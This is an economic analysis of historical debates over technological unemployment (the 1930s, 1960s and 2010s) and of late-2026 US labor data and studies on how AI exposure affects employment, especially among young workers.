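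The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that a ditch-digging machine with two men could do the work of 44, according to extracts on Econlib from Amy Sue Bix's history of the debate. Such figures show what a machine can do on one job, but not how many of the 44 would otherwise have been working in a slump. Bix also describes how cigar makers lost at least 56,000 jobs between 1921 and 1935, when companies were installing rolling machines, people were smoking fewer cigars and the economy was shrinking, so it was hard to tell which jobs were lost for which reason.

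The researcher Meredith Givens attributed no more than 10 to 15 percent of unemployment to mechanization and blamed the rest on "idle machines rather than the busy machines". With a quarter of the workforce unemployed, mechanization would account for at most about 4 percentage points of the unemployment rate. In 1935 the Works Progress Administration, which gave unemployed people public jobs, began a large research project on industrial techniques. The project's director, David Weintraub, calculated in 1937 that output would have to rise 20 percent above its 1929 level to return unemployment to its 1929 level. His calculation included both technology and weak demand, since each rise in productivity increased the spending needed to employ everyone.

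Weintraub was right that productivity had kept growing. Field (2003), in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, compared years near economic peaks, because productivity tends to rise quickly in a recovery whatever happens to technology. The table shows annual growth rates for private business outside farming. Multifactor productivity is output relative to labor and capital combined.

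| Period | Output per hour | Multifactor productivity | Unemployment in the last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1919–1929 | 2.27% | 2.02% | 3.2% |
| 1929–1941 | 2.35% | 2.31% | 9.9% |
| 1941–1948 | 1.71% | 1.29% | 3.8% |

The choice of 1941 as the end year affects the growth estimate. An earlier estimate that stopped in 1937, when unemployment was still 14.3 percent, showed slower multifactor productivity growth than in the 1920s. Field also found that companies kept opening research laboratories through the worst of the slump, and that employment of research scientists and engineers rose by 73 percent between 1929 and 1933.

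In an interview with History News Network, Field said the economy produced almost 40 percent more in 1941 than in 1929 with virtually no more hours of work. If output had returned to its 1929 level, firms would have needed about 29 percent fewer hours than in 1929. Better technology therefore left more people without work for any given shortfall in spending, though it had not caused the shortfall.

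An observer in the 1930s would have seen output far below trend and rising productivity, two of the three signs that together would most strongly suggest an automation demand spiral. The third sign, weak sales making firms automate faster, was missing. Field thinks that progress in chemicals, electrical machinery and aviation was largely independent of the Depression. Railroads were an exception. They could not raise money for new equipment, so they looked for ways to get more out of what they had, and their multifactor productivity growth rose from 1.6 to 2.9 percent a year. Across private business, however, output per hour had grown almost as fast in the 1920s, when sales were strong, as it did in the 1930s.

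The recovery that began in 1933 is weaker evidence against a spiral than it may seem, because it started when the United States left the gold standard and money became easier. Easier money comes from outside the loop, so it could have ended a spiral too.

*The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (Field, 2026) concludes that military spending during the Second World War finally closed the gap between actual and potential output. By Field's figures, federal military spending rose from $6.3 billion in 1941 to $63.4 billion in 1943, when unemployment dropped below 2 percent. The war was not a clean test, because the armed forces had taken 12.1 million people by 1945. The postwar years provide better evidence, because most of those people returned to civilian life and unemployment in 1948 was still only 3.8 percent.

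Later research attributed the Depression mainly to money and demand. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz showed in 1963 that the US money stock fell by about a third between 1929 and 1933 as banks failed. Christina Romer, in *What Ended the Great Depression?* (1992), attributed nearly all the recovery before 1942 to monetary expansion. Ben Bernanke and Martin Parkinson found that productivity in ten manufacturing industries rose and fell with output between 1929 and 1939, and thought it unlikely that technological changes had caused most of these swings. Other economists put more weight on government policy. Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian, for example, argue that New Deal rules delayed recovery by keeping wages too high.

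Economists never clearly answered the theoretical question of whether displaced workers will find new jobs. EconoSpeak's *The 'Technology' Trap* (2014) reproduces part of Gregory Woirol's 1996 history of these debates, which describes three periods of agreement. In the late 1920s, economists thought that customers' savings from cheaper goods would create new jobs. In the 1930s, they expected flexible prices to restore employment. By the late 1940s, Keynesian theorists agreed that nothing in the economy guaranteed that displaced workers would find jobs again. But the profession stopped worrying because the war had brought full employment and governments seemed to know how to keep it. Woirol writes that by the early 1950s economists had returned to the confident views of the late 1920s.

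The economist Hans Neisser warned in 1942 that unemployment statistics alone could neither prove nor refute technological unemployment, because other things were changing too. He compared relying on them to doubting gravity because people seldom fall. Definitions were also vague. Küsters and Schneider point out that if workers lose their jobs to a machine and find others a year later, one economist can call this technological unemployment and another can deny that there was any. The argument lasted about 15 years, from Slichter's article until the wartime boom ended it.

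### The 1960s

Each recovery in the 1950s left unemployment higher than the one before. It was 2.9 percent in 1953, 4.3 percent in 1957 and 5.6 percent at the end of 1960. Meanwhile companies were buying computers and automatic machine tools, and employment in coal mining had nearly halved in seven years.

By 1961, there were two explanations for unemployment. William McChesney Martin, the chair of the Federal Reserve, thought much of it was structural, meaning that people lacked the skills for the available jobs or lived in the wrong places. According to Time's *The Economy*, he warned that massive stimulus would cause inflation and preferred training. Walter Heller, who chaired President Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers, blamed inadequate demand. The Council agreed in *An Answer to Arthur F. Burns*, a reply to one of its former chairs.

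Heller set out the full demand case to a Senate subcommittee in his *Statement Before the Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower* (1963). *Structural unemployment without quotation marks* (Killingsworth, 1979) summarizes the Council's argument that tax revenue rose faster than government spending in every recovery, taking money out of the economy before everyone had found work. The Council argued that a large tax cut would bring unemployment down to 4 percent. It did not oppose training programs, but the $13 billion cut it asked for was about a hundred times the main training budget.

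The labor economist Charles Killingsworth, the best-known critic of this view, argued that the demand for labor had "twisted." Farms and factories needed fewer people with little education, while schools, hospitals and research laboratories needed more graduates. Unemployment had risen among less-educated workers and fallen among the better educated. He accepted that overall demand was too weak, but expected employers to run short of skilled people, and inflation to rise, before unemployment fell to 4 percent.

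The Council had a statistical reply in Edward Kalachek's 1961 study for a congressional committee, which used data for 1948 to 1957 to estimate how high unemployment should be in each occupation and industry, given the national rate. If machines were to blame, unemployment in the most vulnerable groups should have been higher than these estimates, but in most of them it was lower. Killingsworth objected that Kalachek was testing a theory nobody held, in which demand was adequate and structural change had suddenly sped up in 1957. He also thought that broad occupations were a poor guide to education and skill. Both men may have been right about their own questions, because a slow shift against less-educated workers could have happened alongside a general shortage of spending.

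In March 1964, a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. They argued that computers and automatic machines were creating almost unlimited productive capacity that needed less and less human labor. They reasoned that most people could buy only what their jobs paid for, so there would be too few customers for what the machines made, and the government should guarantee everybody an income. Their argument includes the spending link, from lost wages to weak sales, but not the return link, from weak sales to more automation, because they expected machines to spread regardless of sales.

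Congress had passed the tax cut the month before. In August, during what McGee's *Confronting Automation* calls an "automation panic", it created a commission to study automation. Only two of its fourteen members were economists, according to The New York Review of Books, but one was Robert Solow, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on technical progress. The other members included the head of IBM and several union leaders.

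In its 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress first asked whether technology was advancing unusually fast. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by 3.2 percent a year since 1947, compared with 2 percent in the 35 years before the end of the war. Excluding agriculture, the rise was only from 2 to 2.5 percent. One study of 20 major innovations found that the time from basic discovery to commercial use had fallen from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 after 1945. The commission concluded that progress had sped up without a sharp break, and it expected none in the next decade.

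They then compared the growth of output with the growth needed to keep unemployment steady. In the mid-1960s, output per hour was rising by about 2.8 percent a year across the whole economy, and the workforce would soon be growing by 1.9 percent a year. Allowing for slightly shorter hours, output had to grow by more than 4 percent a year to keep unemployment from rising. It had grown by only 2.4 percent a year between 1953 and 1960. From 1960 to 1965 it grew by about 4.6 percent a year, and unemployment fell.

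The Commission estimated that another 0.4 percent of growth a year would have prevented the earlier rise in unemployment. This is probably too low, because it assumes that extra output would not have raised productivity, though it usually does in a recovery. Arthur Okun, then at the Council of Economic Advisers, estimated in 1962 that output had to be about 3 percent higher for unemployment to be one point lower. By that rule, the missing growth was nearer 1.2 percent a year. This was a large shortfall, but the growth needed to close it was well within what the economy achieved after 1960.

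The members wrote that technology had largely determined who lost their jobs, while total demand determined how many people were out of work and for how long. They summed this up as "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Union leaders such as Walter Reuther, who had good reason to blame machines, accepted the analysis but wanted the report to be more urgent.

After about five years of dispute, the unemployment figures seemed to prove Killingsworth's opponents right. According to Conversable Economist (2014), the rate was about 5.0 percent when Congress created the commission and 3.8 percent when the report appeared in February 1966. Consumer prices rose by only 1.6 percent in 1965, so employers had not run into the shortages that Killingsworth expected at 4 percent unemployment.

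The Vietnam War then made the result harder to interpret. Killingsworth later calculated how much of the fall in unemployment, from 5.4 percent in early 1964 to 3.3 percent in early 1969, had nothing to do with the tax cut:

- The draft, and young men who went to college because of the war, lowered the rate by 0.9 points.
- The government expanded its work and training programs and began counting the people in them as employed, which took off another 0.5.
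- Changes in definitions in 1967 removed 0.2.

Together these explain 1.6 of the 2.1 points, or about three-quarters. Without them, Killingsworth concluded, unemployment would not have fallen below about 4.9 percent.

His calculation weakens the case for demand much less if it stops at the end of 1965, when unemployment was 4.1 percent. The 1967 changes had not yet happened, and in mid-1965 the armed forces were no larger than a year earlier. Even if the work and training programs had already had their full effect, they would account for only 0.5 points of the 1.3-point fall. The draft may have contributed a little late in the year, but most of the remaining 0.8 points must have come from stronger demand. Military orders also created demand, so the war casts much more doubt on the tax cut's role than on the view that spending creates jobs.

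The evidence better supports Killingsworth on who benefited. Between 1965 and 1969, employment of less-educated men fell despite the boom, and about half of the new blue-collar jobs between 1965 and 1968 were in defense industries. Inflation passed 5 percent in 1969. In July 1978, with unemployment at 5.7 percent, the Council's chair told reporters that policy should target specific structural problems. Killingsworth thought the earlier misdiagnosis had delayed good employment policies by about ten years.

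### The 2010s

US unemployment reached 10 percent in October 2009 and was still about 9 percent two years later, although output had by then regained its peak. This led many people to suspect that companies had learned to do without the workers they had laid off. In *Race Against the Machine* (2011), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee argued that computers were advancing too quickly for many workers to keep up. In *Labour's Paradise Lost* (2012), Skidelsky returned to Keynes's essay to ask how rich countries would get back to full employment.

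Mismatch was the main structural explanation. In August 2010, Narayana Kocherlakota, president of the Minneapolis Fed, noted that job openings had risen by about a fifth in a year, yet unemployment had not fallen. He estimated that unemployment would have been closer to 6.5 percent than 9.5 percent if openings and unemployment had kept their old relationship. He said the Federal Reserve could not turn construction workers into manufacturing workers.

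Ayşegül Şahin, Joseph Song, Giorgio Topa and Giovanni Violante tested this explanation in *Mismatch Unemployment* (2014). They compared the actual distribution of job seekers and vacancies with the distribution of job seekers that would produce the most hiring. As a simplified example, suppose there are 50 vacancies for builders and 50 for nurses, but 150 unemployed builders and 50 unemployed nurses. If hiring in each occupation equals half the square root of job seekers times vacancies, employers hire about 43 builders and 25 nurses, 68 in total. With 100 job seekers in each occupation, employers would hire 71. Having three times as many builders as nurses looking for work therefore reduces hiring by only about 3 percent.

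Using vacancy data, the four economists found that mismatch between industries and occupations explained at most a third of the rise in unemployment, about 1.7 of the 5 percentage points. Mismatch between places explained almost none of it. Occupational mismatch explained a larger share of the rise among better-educated workers, whom AI may now affect most.

Edward Lazear and James Spletzer reached a similar conclusion in *The United States Labor Market* (2012). Mismatch rose during the recession but then fell at the same rate, as it would if weak demand had caused it. Unemployment was still about 8 percent when they presented the paper to central bankers in August 2012. Kocherlakota changed his mind at about the same time, and in September he proposed keeping interest rates near zero until unemployment fell below 5.5 percent.

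If machines had been replacing people on a large scale in the 2010s, output per hour should have risen quickly, as it did in the 1930s. Instead it grew by only about 1 percent a year, roughly half its long-run average. Such slow growth is strong evidence against mass automation, but the 1930s show that fast growth does not prove that automation caused the unemployment.

The Federal Reserve kept interest rates near zero until December 2015. Unemployment was about 5 percent by then and reached 3.5 percent in September 2019, the lowest rate since 1969, while inflation stayed close to or below the Fed's 2 percent target. In January 2012, most Fed policymakers thought the lowest unemployment rate the economy could sustain was between 5.2 and 6 percent. By December 2019, their median estimate was 4.1 percent.

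Some of the fall in unemployment came from people leaving the workforce, many because they had reached retirement age. But the share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs had also returned to its pre-recession level of about 80 percent, which shows that the extra unemployment after 2008 was mostly due to weak demand. That share was still below its 2000 peak, so imports, automation or both could have done lasting damage before 2008.

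### A good test that comes late

In all three cases, economists stopped arguing mainly because spending rose and people went back to work. This is a good test of whether more spending can reduce unemployment, but it is slow, taking about 15 years in the 1930s and 1940s, five in the 1960s and up to nine in the 2010s. Part of the delay came from governments doing too little to raise spending. E. Cary Brown wrote that fiscal policy had failed to bring recovery in the 1930s "not because it did not work, but because it was not tried".

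Future debates might be settled faster, since vacancy data in the 2010s pointed to weak demand seven years before unemployment reached 3.5 percent. A finance ministry could use the same method for jobs exposed to AI. If accountants were losing work while employers struggled to fill other jobs, mismatch would be rising and training would help. If vacancies were falling in nearly every occupation, weak demand would be the more likely cause.

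Neither method can distinguish an automation demand spiral from an ordinary recession, because stronger spending should raise employment in both. A successful stimulus would show that spending had been too low, but not whether the shortfall was self-reinforcing. The old debates were about whether machines or weak demand caused unemployment, whereas a spiral would involve both.

The precedents also come from a time when no technology could do most cognitive tasks. When spending rose in 1942, 1965 or 2015, employers had to hire because machines could not do most of the extra work. Suppose extra spending would once have created 100,000 office jobs, and AI can now do four-fifths of that work at lower cost. The same spending would create 20,000. A ministry that relied on these precedents might see the weak hiring and conclude that demand had never been the problem, even though the original layoffs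 had cut spending and people in other industries were losing work as a result.

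## What US data show as of late 2026

The earlier debates began when millions of people were out of work. In late 2026 US unemployment is 4.0 percent, so any demand spiral would have to be at an early stage or not captured by the unemployment rate.

### Jobs, hiring and output

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The Bureau of Labor Statistics also lowered its estimates for September and October by a total of 78,000. The revision cut September's gain from 60,000 to 3,000, and job growth averaged 47,000 a month from September through November (Money Tracker Daily, 2026, *Jobs Report*). A single month is weak evidence, though, because monthly changes in 2026 ranged from a loss of 156,000 in February to a gain of 214,000 in March (Brown, 2026, *U.S.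 economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*).

Unemployment fell partly because the workforce shrank, by 178,000 people in November and by a million over the year. This could hide displacement, since people who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed. If those million people had stayed in the workforce without finding jobs, the unemployment rate would be about 4.6 percent. But the decline probably isn't hiding much displacement. The economist Guy Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, doubts that the workforce is really shrinking yet, and reports that 80.7 percent of people aged 25 to 54 had jobs, slightly more than in 2019. Retirement would shrink the workforce without lowering that share.

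Neither of the main recession indicators is close to its threshold. According to Berger's figures, November's unemployment rate was the lowest since January 2025, so the Sahm rule's reading can't be much above 0.1, and the reading on Michaillat and Saez's rule must be low too.

Job openings rose to 7.74 million in October, the most since May 2024 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting*, 2026). Finance and professional services, where AI could do much of the work, led the openings (Irwin, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, 2026). This is evidence against the timetable of the Citrini Research scenario, in which postings for office jobs collapse in the last months of 2026. But employers hired 5.37 million people in October, 104,000 fewer than in September. Openings may also have become a poorer guide to hiring, because there is some evidence that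 generative AI leads employers to post more jobs they have little intention of filling.

Output per hour in nonfarm business grew 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter and output grew 2.6 percent, so hours worked rose only about 0.2 percent. These figures are consistent with firms replacing people with software, but also with firms running out of people to hire. Rainey quotes the economist Carl Weinberg, who takes the second view and calls the labor market "awesomely strong". But hourly wages rose 3.0 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent, and employers competing hard for scarce workers would normally have to offer more.

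### Who is paying for the growth

Real hourly wages were about 0.7 percent lower than a year earlier and hours were 0.2 percent higher, so workers' total real pay fell roughly 0.5 percent. The broader measure in the BLS productivity release, which includes benefits, shows real hourly pay rising 0.7 percent over the year to the third quarter, which makes total real pay about 0.9 percent higher. On either measure, workers could not have bought most of the 2.6 percent of extra output. Companies building data centers and shareholders spending some of their gains probably bought much of the rest.

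Automation may not be why real wages fell, since the second quarter's jump in prices would have cut them whatever firms did with AI.

If displaced office workers were already spending much less, restaurants and shops should be losing staff by now. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs in November, and retail lost 6,000. But the leisure and hospitality loss was only about 0.2 percent of the sector's workforce of around 17 million. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) suggests that employers may be reacting to high interest rates and inflation, which would also hurt restaurants. In a spiral, exposed office jobs shrink first, but employment in professional and business services grew in October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

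### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. It also estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend. Fortune published both figures in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026).

Subtracting the 208,000 from the 319,000 doesn't show that AI has created 111,000 jobs. The first figure is a running total of people who lost jobs over three and a half years, many of whom have presumably found others, while the second is the number of extra jobs that exist now. The two groups of workers also have little in common, since few laid-off programmers become electricians. The construction jobs last only while companies keep building, so an AI investment bust would remove them, but the software that replaced the programmers would still work.

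The layoff count is small, averaging about 5,000 a month, while employers hired more than five million people in October alone. It is also unreliable because it depends on what companies choose to say. A company that hired too many people in 2021 and cuts 1,000 of them in 2026 can tell investors that it misjudged demand or that AI is making it more efficient, and the second explanation is more flattering. Another may replace people with software without mentioning it, to avoid angering customers and staff. A third may cut jobs to pay for data centers, so AI caused the layoffs even though it didn't take over the work.

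Even honest explanations of layoffs would leave out jobs that companies never fill. That is a large omission, because the best payroll data show employers responding to AI, if AI is the cause, mainly by hiring fewer young people.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Those data come from ADP, a payroll processor. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month at the same set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. (Chen here is Ruyu Chen of Stanford, not the Xupeng Chen who wrote the spiral model.) They rank occupations by AI exposure and compare the top two-fifths with the rest.

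Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations more exposed to AI fell about 11 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It grew about 10 percent in less exposed occupations. Employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers. Jobs declined mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and held steady or grew where they use it to help with tasks.

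For workers of all ages combined, there is little sign of displacement. Employment at these firms rose about 6 percent over the period, and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Young workers earn a small share of total wages, so even if the 19 percent gap is real, it would have reduced consumer spending only slightly so far.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused these patterns. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT's release. The gap is also larger in their sample than in national surveys. The sample has few small firms, and job titles are missing for about 30 percent of it, though filling in missing titles where possible barely changes the results.

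Tucker (2026), a Census Bureau economist, found something similar in *You're (not) Hired*, using government records that match employers to employees to compare industries within each state. In the most exposed fifth of industries, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. Hires dropped almost at once. By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered, but only because there were fewer workers to divide by. For example, a firm with 100 young workers that hires 20 a year has a hiring rate of 20 percent. If it shrinks to 88 young workers and hires about 18, the rate is still about 20 percent even though the lost jobs have not come back.

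Other researchers find very little change. The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks how the mix of occupations is changing, because large-scale automation would leave fewer people in the jobs most at risk. The Brookings Institution reported in 2025 that the mix had been broadly stable in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. This measure is designed to detect large, general displacement and could miss a fall in employment confined to people in their early twenties.

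The Danish studies come closer to measuring the effect of AI itself, because they record who uses it. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) links official records of pay and hours to surveys of 25,000 workers from late 2023 and 2024. The workers were in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, by the same researchers, rules out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's launch, although most employers in these occupations had chatbot initiatives and new AI-related tasks were widespread.

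That limit is fairly tight, since users reported saving nearly 3 percent of their working time. If all of that time had come off their paid hours, the loss would probably have shown up in the data. But the result covers Denmark and the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, before there were agents that could finish a day's work unattended.

### Interest rates, weak hiring and earlier recessions

The young-worker gap has several possible causes besides AI. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026), while other critics pointed to overhiring by technology companies, remote work and pandemic distortions. In *Class of 2026*, the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, emphasizes a low hiring rate across the economy. When employers hire and fire little, people with jobs tend to keep them, but those looking for their first job struggle to find one. Axios'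 *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in late 2025 unemployment was 5.6 percent among recent graduates and 4.2 percent overall, close to the widest gap on record.

Tucker estimates that interest rate shocks could account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young workers' employment, or about 3 of the 12 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked and remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. Interest rates therefore seem to explain at most part of the gap.

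A harder problem is that the industries exposed to AI today also shed young workers around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, before generative AI existed, according to *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026). The table shows how employment changed in 21 states, in log points, which are close to percentages.

| | 2001 and aftermath | 2008–09 and aftermath | 2022 to late 2025 |
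|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
| Ages 22–24, other industries | +6.2 | −9.0 | +8.2 |
| Ages 35–44, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | +2.3 |
| Ages 35–44, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | +6.9 |
| Relative fall for the young in exposed industries | −16.8 | −19.3 | −17.8 |

The last row shows the gap between exposed and other industries for the young minus the same gap for the older group. This difference is about as large now as it was in the two recessions, so its size alone does not show an effect of AI.

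Unlike the other episodes, the recent one occurred without a recession, and older workers' employment in exposed industries seems to have held up, although that estimate is imprecise. Meng and Chen also measured the gap in 30 periods without a downturn between 2004 and 2019, and nearly all the results lay between −8.4 and +8.3. Young workers in exposed industries have therefore fared as they would in a recession while the economy grew. AI could explain this, but so could a slump confined to industries such as technology and finance. Chance cannot be ruled out either, because when Meng and Chen reshuffled the exposure labels among industries within each broad sector, about one shuffle in eight produced a gap as large as the real one.

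### What "no clear effect" leaves open

Most studies that compare exposed with less exposed occupations find no clear fall in employment, and Meng and Chen include the Budget Lab's May 2026 report among them. In Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, the authors ask how large a fall such studies could have missed. The argument has five steps:

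1. Measure how much of each occupation's work people are seen doing with AI. Tasks that AI does alone count in full and tasks that it helps with count half.
2. Convert this into working time. In surveys, employed Americans said they spent 4.1 percent of their work hours using generative AI in late 2024 and as much as 6.3 percent by mid-2026. Meng and Chen assume that each occupation's AI time is proportional to its exposure.
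3. Let *q* be the fall in employment per unit of AI time. If an occupation does 10 percent of its work with AI and *q* is 0.2, its employment falls by about 2 percent.
4. Work out what *q* would be if employers turned all the time saved into job cuts. Workers report saving about 36 minutes for every 100 minutes they use AI, so *q* would be 0.36.
5. Find the largest *q* that the employment data allow. Meng and Chen redo the Budget Lab's comparison with a national household survey. Their best estimate is that employment in exposed occupations rose 1.3 percent relative to the rest between early 2022 and early 2026. The 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 5.0 percent to a rise of 7.6 percent, and the largest *q* that fits is 0.39.

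Since 0.39 is above 0.36, the data do not rule out that employers turned every hour saved into lost jobs. The table shows roughly what each value of *q* implies, using a gap of about 13 percentage points in AI time between exposed and other occupations, approximately the gap in Meng and Chen's figures.

| *q* | Meaning | Change in exposed employment relative to the rest | Within the interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
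| 0 | AI use costs no jobs | 0 | Yes |
| 0.18 | Half of the time saved becomes lost jobs | −2.3% | Yes |
| 0.36 | All of it does | −4.6% | Yes |
| 0.39 | Upper bound | −5.0% | At the edge |
| 0.50 | More jobs lost than time saved | −6.4% | No |

A second comparison gives a looser bound, 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35. Official employment figures for 686 occupations don't exclude full conversion either.

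None of this is evidence that employers cut that many jobs. The best estimate in the Budget Lab comparison is a small relative rise, and *q* = 0.36 is near the bottom of the range consistent with the data. So "no clear effect" is compatible with anything from no displacement to a good deal of it. If employers had converted all the time that workers reported saving, at most 2.2 percent of work hours, into job cuts, the loss would be about 3.6 million jobs, some 17 times Goldman's count of layoffs.

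Meng and Chen list several weaknesses. They chose important parts of the method after seeing the results. They assume that employment responds to AI time in the same way in every occupation, and that no other trend separates exposed jobs from the rest. Workers who move from exposed jobs to others make the relative decline overstate job losses. One version of the test also excluded full conversion in an earlier run with 499 simulations, but not when they increased the number to about two million.

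The assumption about working time may matter most. Across 22 broad occupation groups, AI time rises only about a quarter as steeply with exposure as step 2 assumes. If the same held for individual occupations, full conversion would lower exposed employment by only about 1 percent relative to the rest, which these studies would have little chance of detecting. Meng and Chen caution that the group figures cannot establish that the pattern holds for individual occupations. The surveys also ask people how they spend their own time, so they may miss software that runs unattended.

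### Displacement without a test of the loop

These studies measure whether exposed workers lost ground relative to others. That is evidence about displacement but not about the spending link or the return link, so none of the studies tests the demand loop.

Studies that compare more exposed jobs with less exposed ones would tend to hide a loop. Suppose AI removes 5 percent of exposed jobs, and the lost spending then removes 3 percent of other jobs, in restaurants and shops. The gap between the two groups is then only 2 percentage points, so a researcher would understate displacement just when it was doing the most damage. Meng and Chen note that comparing young workers with older ones has a similar effect, since anything that changes both groups' employment in the same proportion cancels out. These relative studies therefore need checking against economy-wide figures, which for now show growing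 output and low unemployment.

The largest displacement consistent with the null results would also be too small, so far, to cause an obvious shortage of spending. If firms had stopped paying for 2.2 percent of work hours, the labor share would be about 1.2 percentage points lower. That income would go to owners, and if they spent 35 cents of each extra dollar, spending would initially fall by about 0.8 percent of output. Growth in technology companies' investment since 2024 adds about 0.75 percent after imports, which would offset nearly all of the loss. Total spending could therefore stay healthy despite large displacement, as long as the investment continues.

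### What Federal Reserve officials could recognize

Federal Reserve officials discussed this problem throughout 2026 but did not claim to have solved it. In February, Lisa Cook described a combination of strong growth and rising unemployment. As of late 2026, US data show strong growth but not rising unemployment.

AI could displace many people before the unemployment rate, the main figure that central bankers watch, changes much. In the household survey, the employment gap for people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations reached about 13 percent between July 2025 and September 2026, although it is much smaller under another method that Meng and Chen tried. Over the same period, unemployment in that group changed by only 0.1 percentage points relative to others. Employment of young people was flat in exposed jobs while it grew elsewhere, so the gap consisted of jobs that were never added.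 Those who might have taken them seem to have found other work, stayed in education or stopped looking.

Recognizing the displacement would not settle how to respond. With prices rising 3.7 percent a year, cutting interest rates is risky. If unemployment rose in 2027 and inflation stayed at that rate, Cook's argument would support leaving rates alone and helping people retrain. That would be a serious mistake if weak demand were causing the unemployment.
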